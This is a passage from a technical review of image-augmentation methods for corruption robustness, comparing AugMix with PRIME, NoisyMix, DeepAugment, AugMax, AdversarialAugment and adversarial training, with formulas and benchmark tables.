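Ready-made versions of AugMix often contain only the image alterations. The documentation of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, describes a transform with three chains, a random length of one to three operations and $\alpha = 1$, as in the paper, but no setting for the consistency loss. To include the loss, users have to keep the original image, apply the transform twice and add the loss to their own training code.

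The torchvision default also restores brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, which Hendrycks and colleagues had removed. A fair score on ImageNet-C requires setting `all_ops` to false. Composer, another training library, provides a separate "corruption safe" set of operations for this purpose. The extra operations may well help a classifier in actual use.

Trained networks are also available. The release notes of *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models*, a widely used collection, list a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix at 79% clean accuracy, 1.5 points higher than the network from the original paper. The notes don't include a corruption score.

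### How AugMix goes wrong

Mixup is an augmentation method that blends two different training images and their labels. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, the Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.3%. They suggest that the combination more often causes manifold intrusion, in which an altered image looks like a member of another category but keeps its old label.

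Other ways of blending two images can work with AugMix. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) reports that applying Puzzle Mix, a more selective method, to pairs of AugMix images lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C to 29.9%, the lowest published figure at the time. The best AugMix network in the original paper had a 34.9% error, but the networks may not be the same, so the difference can't be credited to Puzzle Mix alone.

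Operations that change the correct label are a more general danger. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the colours of a bird in a photograph with those of another image, which made it look like a different species. AugMix would penalise the network for classifying the two versions differently, so the network would learn to ignore colour differences that distinguish species. The same could happen in any task where the label depends on colour, position or orientation. Before training, it's worth checking a few dozen altered images to see whether a person would still give them the same label.

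### AugMix as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new methods with AugMix, but it is no longer the strongest. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, Modas and colleagues list an mCE of 65.3 for AugMix, 60.4 for DeepAugment and 57.5 for their own method, PRIME. DeepAugment and AugMix together reach 53.6. These results date from 2021, so beating only standalone AugMix is weak evidence that a new method is competitive.

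AugMix's small effect on clean accuracy remains an advantage. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared five augmentation methods with ordinary training. On ImageNet, AugMix reduced clean accuracy by 0.15 points, the smallest loss of the five, while PixMix reduced it by 2.62 and DeepAugment by 4.43. On CIFAR-100, AugMix raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points, but the standard network reached only 64.8%, compared with 76–80% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A better-trained standard network would leave less room for such a gain.

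Attempts to learn AugMix's settings during training have had mixed results. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) reports a ResNet-50 with higher clean accuracy than ordinary AugMix (78.2% compared with 77.5%) but a worse mCE (68.2 compared with 65.3). The researchers attribute the worse mCE to training for only six epochs, each of which took about 15 hours.

Some comparisons that include AugMix do not measure corruption robustness. *InstructMixup* (2026) fine-tunes two pretrained networks, CLIP ResNet-50 and DINOv2, on bird photographs with AugMix and other methods, and compares the resulting accuracy.

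Several newer methods use AugMix as a component. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that NoisyMix, which includes AugMix and its consistency loss, ranks first for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 corruptions on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes a version in which an adversarial example replaces one of the two copies. *Suppress and Diversify* lists other methods that extend the blending to image styles and frequencies.

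AugMix's score as a baseline depends on which version the researchers used. *Robustmix* gives AugMix an mCE of 68.4, copied from the original paper, beside 68.1 for a network trained with Mixup for 200 epochs, which makes the two methods look equal. The 65.3 of AugMix's published weights is a more suitable figure, because the standard network in the same table scores 76.9. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues compare PixMix with an AugMix network that scores 71.0 because they left out the consistency loss to save memory.

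## Choosing among other augmentation methods

Several augmentation methods beat AugMix on corrupted images. For ImageNet, the easiest to recommend are PRIME, which applies random filters, warps and colour changes, and DeepAugment, which passes images through deliberately damaged image-processing networks. A ResNet-50 trained with both correctly classifies 59.9% of ImageNet-C images, compared with 48.3% for one trained with AugMix. Methods that search for the most damaging alteration of each image need considerably more computation, and their gains over random alterations range from almost zero to about seven points of mCE.

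### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

The simplest alternatives use mostly the same operations as AutoAugment but drop its learned rules for combining them. RandAugment applies a few randomly chosen operations, all at one preset strength. TrivialAugment applies a single random operation at a random strength, which leaves almost nothing to tune. Neither method blends augmented images or adds a consistency loss, so training takes about as much compute as with ordinary flips and crops.

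AutoAugment and RandAugment were designed to improve clean accuracy. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, warn that both do poorly on corruptions such as blur and speckle noise. That may be too harsh, because Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, compared published ResNet-50 networks and found that AutoAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 45.7%, and clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.6%. Some of the gain on ImageNet-C comes from the overlap between AutoAugment's transformations and the test corruptions.

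TrivialAugment did better than AugMix in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, which trained the same Wide ResNet with many methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random Erasing masks part of the image. The noise is applied to random patches and excludes the types of noise in the test set.

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet-C |
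|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4 | 48.1 | 62.0 | 24.7 |
| AugMix | 78.8 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 36.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 39.6 |
| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise | 81.8 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 40.3 |

Like AutoAugment, TrivialAugment overlaps with the test corruptions, so its 2.0-point lead over AugMix on CIFAR-100-C is doubtful. On a second set of corruptions, chosen to be less like the usual ones, the two methods were nearly equal on CIFAR-100 (58.6% and 58.3%), though TrivialAugment kept a 3.4-point lead on Tiny ImageNet. These figures are the best of three runs for each method, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

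The gain in clean accuracy is much better supported. PyTorch's best ready-made classifiers combine TrivialAugment with Random Erasing, Mixup and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. Starting from that recipe gives a stronger baseline than the standard networks in most robustness papers.

### PRIME

PRIME replaces AugMix's list of operations with three families of random alterations, each defined by a short formula. Modas and colleagues wanted the alterations to be as varied as possible for a given strength and smoothness, so they used the principle of maximum entropy to derive the probability distributions from which the alterations are drawn.

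**Random filters** replace each pixel with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours. The filter is $\delta + \omega'$, where $\delta$ leaves the image unchanged and the entries of $\omega'$ are small random numbers. This changes the balance of coarse and fine detail.

**Random warps.** Each point $r$ of the image moves by a displacement built from smooth waves,

$$\tau'(r) = \sum_{i^2+j^2 \le K^2} \beta_{i,j}\, \sin(\pi i r_1)\sin(\pi j r_2)$$

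where the $\beta_{i,j}$ are random and $K$ limits how fine the ripples can be. The sines are zero at the edges, so the border stays in place.

**Random colour curves.** A pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 becomes

$$\gamma(x) = x + \sum_{n=0}^{K} \beta_n \sin(\pi n x)$$

with separate random $\beta_n$ for red, green and blue. With only $\beta_1 = 0.1$, for instance, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.6, while 0 and 1 don't change.

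PRIME works much like AugMix. It builds several chains of randomly chosen alterations, each at a random strength, and blends the results with the original image. Modas and colleagues set the range of strengths by eye, making it as wide as they could while keeping the object recognisable.

PRIME excludes added noise because the benchmark forbids training on it. But its random filters can blur an image slightly and its colour curves can brighten it, so PRIME probably comes closer to the test corruptions than AugMix does. Where PRIME scores much better, this similarity may be part of the reason.

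The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Training | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.0 | 49.7 | 76.1 | 38.1 |
| AugMix | 88.7 | 60.7 | 77.5 | 48.3 |
| DeepAugment | 86.3 | 67.7 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| PRIME | 85.9 | 71.6 | 77.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 86.5 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 58.1 |
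| DeepAugment and PRIME | 84.9 | 74.9 | 75.5 | 59.9 |

On ImageNet, PRIME beat AugMix by 6.7 points, although it trained for only 100 epochs and without the consistency loss. On ImageNet-100, PRIME used the consistency loss and beat AugMix by 10.9 points, but its clean accuracy was 2.8 points lower. When training also includes DeepAugment, the gap between PRIME and AugMix is only 1.8 points on both test sets.

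PRIME needs no additional data or networks. Training on ImageNet-100 took 1.27 times as long as standard training, slightly longer than with AugMix.

Modas and colleagues also tried a cheap correction at test time, which works with any of these methods. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages collected in training, and corruption shifts those averages. The correction mixes the training average $z_s$ with the average $z_t$ over $n$ unlabelled corrupted images:

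$$\hat{z} = \frac{N}{N+n}\, z_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\, z_t$$

With $N = 16$ and eight corrupted images, the old values get two thirds of the weight in the new average and the corrupted images get one third. This raised PRIME's accuracy on ImageNet-100-C from 71.6% to 75.3%, about as much as adding DeepAugment to the training did. The method suits a camera that sends several pictures taken in the same fog, but not isolated photographs.

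Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (CVPR 2024) also changes the frequency content of training images, but by adding wave patterns like those in Yin and colleagues' sensitivity maps. Each pattern affects a single frequency, so the method can change frequencies that rotations and colour changes barely affect.

### PixMix

PixMix blends training photographs with pictures that belong to no category. In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues use fractals and feature visualisations, which are images computed to maximise the response of one unit in a neural network. They collected 4,700 visualisations from the early layers of several networks. The blended image keeps the photograph's label, so the classifier has to recognise a frog, for example, through a complicated pattern. Unlike random noise, these patterns have edges and repeated shapes.

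The pictures are easy to store and require no additional network during training. But training on them lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 2.6 points, compared with almost no loss for AugMix.

IPMix, a later method that also mixes in unrelated pictures, reached 91.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 71.4% on CIFAR-100-C, according to figures quoted in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. This approach can therefore compete with the best methods on small images.

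### NoisyMix

NoisyMix combines AugMix with noise and Mixup. It can blend two images in their pixels or in the signals of a hidden layer. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, Erichson and colleagues calculate

$$M_{\lambda,\xi}(x,x') = (1+\sigma_1\,\xi^{\text{mult}}) \odot \big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x'\big) + \sigma_2\,\xi^{\text{add}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random mixing proportion, and the two $\xi$ terms are random noise, one multiplied with each value and the other added to it. The network learns to predict the two labels in the same proportions. A consistency loss penalises differences between its predictions for the mixed originals and for the mixed AugMix copies.

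To find out which ingredients matter, they trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with different combinations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Ingredients | Clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 47.4 |
| Noise | 79.1 | 49.5 |
| Mixup | 81.8 | 53.2 |
| Mixup and noise | 80.2 | 58.7 |
| AugMix images | 79.1 | 64.0 |
| AugMix images and consistency loss | 80.5 | 66.9 |
| Same, with Mixup | 82.1 | 69.3 |
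| Same, with Mixup and noise (NoisyMix) | 81.3 | 71.9 |

The AugMix images account for most of the gain, but Mixup and noise add 5.0 points to full AugMix. Noise on its own helps little, and adding it to AugMix without Mixup gives no further gain (66.7%). Mixup's contribution is surprising, because applying AugMix on top of Mixup increased the error in the original AugMix experiments. Mixing in hidden layers may explain the difference.

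With ResNet-50, NoisyMix scored 52.3% on ImageNet-C and AugMix scored 48.3%. Much of that lead comes from the noise corruptions, where training on noise gives NoisyMix an advantage. Without them, the scores were 52.4% and 50.5%. Clean accuracy was nearly equal, at 77.6% and 77.5%. NoisyMix's predictions were also steadier, with a mean flip rate of 28.5% compared with 37.6% for AugMix.

Some of this robustness remains when the networks are fine-tuned for another task. Erichson and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 77.1% for the standard network, 79.9% for AugMix and 81.8% for NoisyMix. These gains are modest, but they require no extra work from someone who is downloading a trained network anyway.

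### Stylized ImageNet and DeepAugment

Stylized ImageNet uses repainted photographs to make a network rely less on texture. A widely used way of repainting a photograph in the style of a painting first turns both into feature maps, the grids of numbers that a network's filters produce. It then combines them:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

For each filter, the formula replaces the mean $\mu(c)$ and spread $\sigma(c)$ of the photograph's features $c$ with those of the painting's features $s$. Where a filter responds strongly still depends on the photograph, which preserves its shapes. A second network turns the result back into an image.

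Training on Stylized ImageNet improves corruption accuracy less than AugMix does, and in Erichson and colleagues' comparison it lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 74.9%. Stylised images are still useful when added to AugMix and as part of the newer method described below.

DeepAugment alters images in less predictable ways. It uses two image-to-image networks, one built to increase resolution (EDSR) and one for compression (CAE), and modifies each network while it processes a photograph. Calian and colleagues count 17 kinds of modification for EDSR and 9 for CAE, including setting weights to zero, flipping their signs, rescaling them and shuffling the signals between layers. The output shows the same object with strange colours, smears or grain.

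Tampering with the two networks requires detailed knowledge of both. Running them takes a lot of computation, so people generate and store the distorted images before training, which means the classifier does not get new distortions every epoch.

DeepAugment and AugMix combine well because they help with different corruptions. The table gives error rates in per cent, by group of corruptions, for ResNet-50 networks that Calian and colleagues trained on ImageNet images resized to 128 by 128 pixels. The low resolution makes these figures unsuitable for comparison with those in other papers.

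| Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0 | 71.4 | 53.1 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 72.5 | 66.3 | 48.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepAugment | 52.5 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 |
| Both | 50.7 | 61.2 | 44.7 | 59.1 |

DeepAugment cut the error on noise by 23.5 points but barely changed the error on digital corruptions, where AugMix did better. The large gain on noise suggests that some of DeepAugment's distortions resemble grain.

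Wang and colleagues found that adding DeepAugment to AugMix raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on full-resolution ImageNet-C from 34.6% to 45.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Results on small images are less consistent. On Tiny ImageNet-C, they measured a gain of 3.8 points, while *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports only 0.2. The second study enlarged the images before distorting them, which may have weakened the effect.

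Using a larger classifier with the two methods can also reduce corruption error. A ResNeXt-101 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment has an mCE of 44.5, compared with 53.6 for a ResNet-50 trained the same way.

### Stylised synthetic images

A December 2025 study, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, adds images generated by a diffusion model to the training set and repaints some of them using style transfer. The generated images usually have good shapes, but their textures can look wrong, so the researchers expected style transfer to help by replacing the textures. They used a million generated images and 1,000 paintings, and also applied TrivialAugment. The best mixture was about half real and half generated images.

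The table below gives percentage accuracy for each combination of ingredients. The corruption scores include the four validation corruptions, so they differ slightly from scores on the usual 15.

| Ingredients | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Synthetic images | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| Style transfer | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
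| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| Synthetic images and style transfer | 81.3 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 39.2 |
| Synthetic images and TrivialAugment | 82.3 | 67.1 | 73.7 | 45.6 |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, nearly all of the robustness comes from style transfer and TrivialAugment, and synthetic images add a further 1.5 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the synthetic images add 3.6 points of corruption accuracy and 5.0 points of clean accuracy. These gains may come partly from additional data, since the generator for Tiny ImageNet was trained on the much larger ImageNet.

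Style transfer raised clean accuracy here, whereas Stylized ImageNet lowered it. Stylized ImageNet used a fixed set of restyled photographs, while the newer method gives new styles to a random share of the images in each epoch. This may explain the difference, but the data sets also differ.

Repainting worsened the synthetic images' Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of how far a set of generated images is from real ones in a network's features. For CIFAR-100, the FID was 3.3 without repainting, 9.6 at the repainting rate that gave the best accuracy on clean images, and 13.1 at the rate that gave the best accuracy on corrupted images. Selecting synthetic training images by FID could therefore discard the most useful ones.

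After 600 epochs of training, the method reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, while NoisyMix, trained for as long, reached 92.8% and 72.8%. On Tiny ImageNet-C, the paper reports 50.86% in its abstract but 50.15% in its results table; NoisyMix reached 41.3%. The method's CIFAR scores also required Random Erasing and added noise, and the CIFAR-100 score required noise in the hidden layers as well.

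Other additions mostly lowered accuracy. Mixup and CutMix together lowered it by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-C and 2.7 on Tiny ImageNet-C. AugMix's consistency loss tripled the number of images per step, but lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 2.9 points on the same two datasets and raised it by only 0.2 on CIFAR-10-C. Methods that work well with AugMix may therefore not work here.

An epoch took 2.6 to 2.7 times as long as in standard training, similar to NoisyMix on Tiny ImageNet. Tuning several mixing rates for each data set takes additional time. The method has no results on full-size ImageNet, so it is most relevant to small images.

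### AugMax

Random alterations waste effort on images that the classifier already handles easily. Adversarial choice looks for difficult ones instead. AugMax, by Wang and colleagues, does this by changing a single step of AugMix. It still picks the operations at random, but then searches for the blending weights $w$ and the share $m$ of the original image that raise the loss most:

$$\max_{m,\,w}\; J\Big(\theta,\; m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x),\; y\Big)$$

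AugMax searches over only four numbers per image, instead of thousands of pixels, and takes up to five small steps on ImageNet and ten on smaller images. The training loss weights the original and AugMax images equally and adds a consistency term that also includes an ordinary AugMix copy.

AugMax images made training harder, and AugMax alone improved little on AugMix. Wang and colleagues traced this to the layers that normalise a network's signals. Clean and AugMax images have different statistics, so a shared average suits neither. Their solution, DuBIN, keeps separate averages for the two kinds of image. It also sends half of the signals through a layer that rescales each image separately.

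The table gives accuracy in per cent for a Wide ResNet, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, usual normalisation | 89.01 ± 0.03 | 64.56 ± 0.04 |
| AugMix with DuBIN | 89.74 ± 0.35 | 65.02 ± 0.58 |
| AugMax, separate averages only | 89.60 ± 0.62 | 65.06 ± 0.28 |
| AugMax with DuBIN | 90.67 ± 0.16 | 66.35 ± 0.21 |

DuBIN improved AugMix by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C, over 40% of the full method's 1.7-point gain. The adversarial search contributed 0.9 points.

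The gain over AugMix depends on the network and data set. It was between 0.9 and 3.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and between 1.8 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100-C, with the largest network benefiting most. On Tiny ImageNet-C it was 1.8 points. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-18 gained just 0.4 points and lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy, while each epoch took 1.45 times as long as with AugMix. That is a small gain for the extra training time and lost clean accuracy, though a larger network might gain more.

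Giving the adversarial search more control reduced robustness. Wang and colleagues also used the search to set the strength of each operation, such as the angle of a rotation. With random blending, accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 56.9%, below AugMix's 62.7%. When the search controlled both strengths and blending, accuracy fell to 38.7%, compared with 48.5% for standard training. Robustness seems to require training images that are varied as well as difficult, and a search that controls everything removes the variety.

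### AdversarialAugment

AdversarialAugment (AdA), by Calian and colleagues, turns DeepAugment's random tampering into a search. It passes the image through a corruption network $c$ with weights $\phi$, and looks for the small change $\delta$ in those weights that raises the classifier's loss most:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J\big(\theta,\; c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\; y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \nu\,\|\phi_i\|_2 \;\text{ for every layer } i$$

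At $\nu = 0.015$, a value that worked on CIFAR-10, the change to each layer's weights is at most 1.5% of their size. If the image is still too distorted, AdA blends it with the original until the two are similar enough. AdA works with any trained image-to-image network, so nobody has to design the distortions by hand.

The method also has a theoretical argument behind it. A classifier's loss on the worst corruption in a set is at least as high as its loss on any other, so a classifier that handles the worst one handles them all. But this argument only covers corruptions that the network $c$ can produce. Calian and colleagues tested which ones it can produce by adjusting the weights of EDSR and CAE to imitate each CIFAR-10-C corruption. Both networks came close on most corruptions, but not on brightness or snow.

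The table shows the error rate on CIFAR-10-C and the mCE on low-resolution ImageNet before and after adding AdA. AdA used EDSR on CIFAR-10 and four corruption networks on ImageNet.

| Other augmentation | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | ImageNet mCE | ImageNet clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 → 15.5 | 82.4 → 75.0 | 74.9 → 73.2 |
| AugMix | 12.3 → 9.4 | 77.1 → 72.3 | 74.3 → 71.7 |
| DeepAugment | 11.9 → 12.4 | 73.0 → 65.5 | 72.3 → 70.6 |
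| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0 → 7.8 | 70.1 → 62.9 | 71.6 → 69.3 |

On ImageNet, AdA lowered the mCE in every combination, including by 7.2 points when added to both AugMix and DeepAugment. On CIFAR-10-C, it improved that combination by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The gain in the top row is large partly because the baseline was weak. The standard network reached only 91.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while other studies report about 95%.

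AdA needs the most computation of the augmentation methods discussed here. Each search step requires a forward and a backward pass through both the classifier and the corruption network, and AdA takes ten steps on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. It also needs separate weight changes for each image, and on ImageNet memory limits restricted the search to one image at a time on each processor. Results also depend on the corruption network. CAE, for example, blurs its output, which helped on ImageNet but damaged the small CIFAR images and reduced clean accuracy to 75.2%.

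### Random and adversarial choice with a weather model

AugMax and AdA differ from their random counterparts in more than the search. A direct comparison needs one source of alterations with several ways of choosing among them, which is what Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, provide. They used a generator that has learned to add weather to pictures of traffic signs. A short list of numbers, the nuisance code, determines what the weather looks like. They compared three ways of choosing the code:

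- **Random:** draw one code.
- **Worst of ten:** draw ten codes and keep the one with the highest loss.
- **Gradient search:** change the code in ten steps that raise the loss.

They trained a small network on 19,610 clear images of 14 kinds of sign, with five seeds per method. The table gives percentage accuracy at the highest of five test severities, after training with the generator at its strong setting.

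| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | below 70 | 57.9 |
| AugMix images, no consistency loss | about 55 | 29.7 |
| Random weather | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Worst of ten | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Gradient search | 75.8 | 62.8 |

Choosing the weather at random or by gradient search made no difference in snow, but gradient search had an advantage in rain. With the generator at a milder setting, accuracy in heavy rain rose to 66.1% for random weather and 70.2% for gradient search. The 4.1-point gap was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2), but the milder setting mattered more, adding 6.9 and 7.4 points respectively. It therefore makes sense to tune the strength of random alterations before trying a gradient search, which takes more compute.

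Calibration hardly depended on the choice of method either. At the highest severity, the calibration error was about 20% in snow and 20–22% in rain for all three methods, compared with more than 30% for standard training. The differences between random choice and gradient search were not significant.

Choosing a code at random takes one pass through the generator per image, while the other two methods repeat their computation ten times. Starting the gradient search from the worst of ten random codes took even more computation and did not improve accuracy in heavy rain.

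The weak result for AugMix is weak evidence about AugMix in general, because the test left out the consistency loss, which is part of the method, and used a very small network and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The weather generator also has an unfair advantage in this test, because it learned to imitate snow and rain from corrupted images. A learned weather model is best suited to cases where the likely corruption is known in advance and example images are available.

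### The methods side by side

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, PRIME is a good first alternative to AugMix, and DeepAugment can be added if there is enough compute and storage for its distorted images. For small images, TrivialAugment with patches of noise gives much of the benefit of the more complicated methods. NoisyMix is a good option where stable predictions matter.

The rows without a dagger give accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ImageNet-C, and are roughly comparable. Rows marked † come from other networks or data sets and are not comparable with the rest. In those rows, the figure in brackets is for the standard network from the same experiment. Training times are relative to standard training and come from various networks. A dash means that the studies discussed here give no figure.

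| Method | Extra data or networks | Training time | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Stacks with AugMix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 1 | 76.1 | 39.2 | – |
| AugMix | None | 1.2–1.4 | 77.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Stylized ImageNet | Style network, paintings | Images made beforehand | 74.9 | 45.2 | Yes |
| DeepAugment | Two image networks | Images made beforehand | 76.7 | 52.6 | Yes |
| NoisyMix | None | 2.1–2.7 | 77.6 | 52.3 | Includes it |
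| PRIME | None | 1.3 | 77.0 | 55.0 | Replaces its operations |
| PixMix † | Fractals, feature visualisations | – | 2.6 points below standard | – | – |
| TrivialAugment † (CIFAR-100) | None | About 1 | 81.9 (77.4) | 65.0 (48.1) | – |
| Stylised synthetic images † (CIFAR-100) | Generated images, style network, paintings | 2.6–2.7 | 82.4 (77.4) | 71.1 (48.1) | Not with its consistency loss |
| AugMax † (ImageNet, ResNet-18) | None | 2.0 | 67.6 (69.8) | 35.0 (30.9) | Builds on it |
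| AdA † (CIFAR-10) | One to four image networks | Ten search steps per image | 93.4 (91.2) | 84.5 (70.6) | Yes |
| Random learned weather † (traffic signs, heavy rain) | Weather generator | One generator pass per image | – | 66.1 (57.9) | – |

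## Adversarial training against corruptions

AugMax and AdversarialAugment find a damaging version of each image by adjusting a blend or an image-processing network, whereas ordinary adversarial training changes the pixels directly. Ordinary adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images, but only with perturbations much smaller than researchers normally use to defend against attacks. The best setting raises a ResNet-18's accuracy by almost 9 points on CIFAR-10-C. The gain is less than one point on ImageNet-100-C, which has photographs of ordinary size.

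### The objective and how to solve it

Adversarial training puts one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner problem is to find the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on image $x$, within the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ and with all pixel values between 0 and 1. The outer problem is to choose parameters $\theta$ that make the loss on the changed images low. $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training uses $p = \infty$, which limits the change to each pixel value, and $\ell_2$ adversarial training uses $p = 2$, which limits the length of the whole change.

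Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so the usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, it moves up the loss here:

1. **Start** with $\delta = 0$ or a random change within the radius.
2. **Compute the gradient** of the loss with respect to the pixel values. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. **Take a step** of size $\alpha$. For $\ell_\infty$, every pixel value moves by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. For $\ell_2$, the whole image moves by a length of $\alpha$ along the gradient.
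4. **Project** the result back inside the radius. For $\ell_\infty$, this means cutting every entry of $\delta$ off at $\pm\epsilon$, and for $\ell_2$, shrinking $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. Then clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4, often ten times, and update the network's parameters on the final $x + \delta$.

For an image with two pixel values and a loss gradient of $(3, -4)$, an $\ell_\infty$ step of 1/255 changes the values by $(+1/255, -1/255)$, while an $\ell_2$ step of 0.1 changes them by $(0.06, -0.08)$. The $\ell_2$ step changes the second value more because the loss is more sensitive to it.

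With ten attack steps, each weight update needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one, consistent with the often-quoted tenfold increase in training time. The one-step form sets $\alpha = \epsilon$ and needs only two passes. For $\ell_\infty$, this is Goodfellow and colleagues' attack.

One-step adversarial training can fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the one-step attack but not PGD. At small radii it works as well as training with PGD, so Kireev and colleagues used one step for most of their experiments, and ten steps only for $\ell_\infty$ radii of 8/255 and 10/255.

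### Conflicting results

Early papers disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. Rusak and colleagues tested published ImageNet networks and found large losses in accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Training | ImageNet-C | Without the 3 noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.1 | 32.0 |
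| ResNet-152 | Standard | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| AlexNet | Standard | 21.1 | 23.9 |
| AlexNet | Universal adversarial | 22.2 | 23.1 |

Universal adversarial training uses a single perturbation for all images instead of a separate one for each. It did slightly better than standard training overall, but not on corruptions other than noise.

Ford and colleagues had reported the opposite for CIFAR-10-C. A published Wide ResNet, adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, had a corruption accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for a standard one. Most of this gain was on noise. When their figures are averaged by group, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 77.8% on the three noise corruptions they included, but by only about one point on the other twelve. Among those twelve, it rose by 29 points on frosted glass blur and fell by 15 to 18 points on contrast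 and fog.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also reported that a variant of adversarial training called adversarial logit pairing improved robustness on Tiny ImageNet-C. Rusak and colleagues point out that later work found this variant does not make networks more robust to attacks, so its success on corruptions is hard to attribute to adversarial robustness.

### The radius explains most of the disagreement

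Both sides had tested published networks, whose makers had chosen the training radius to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues varied the radius. Their ResNet-18 scored 74.6% on CIFAR-10-C with standard training. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual radius of 8/255 lowered it slightly, to 73.8%.

The $\ell_2$ results follow the same pattern. The table gives accuracy in per cent at different training radii, with 0 for standard training.

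| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
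| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |

Adversarial training with a radius of just 0.01 raises accuracy by 3.6 points. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length alters each value by about a twentieth of one brightness level. The best radius ranges from about 0.05 for frost to 0.5 for impulse noise. No radius helps with brightness, and accuracy on fog and contrast falls at every radius tried, much as it does after noise training.

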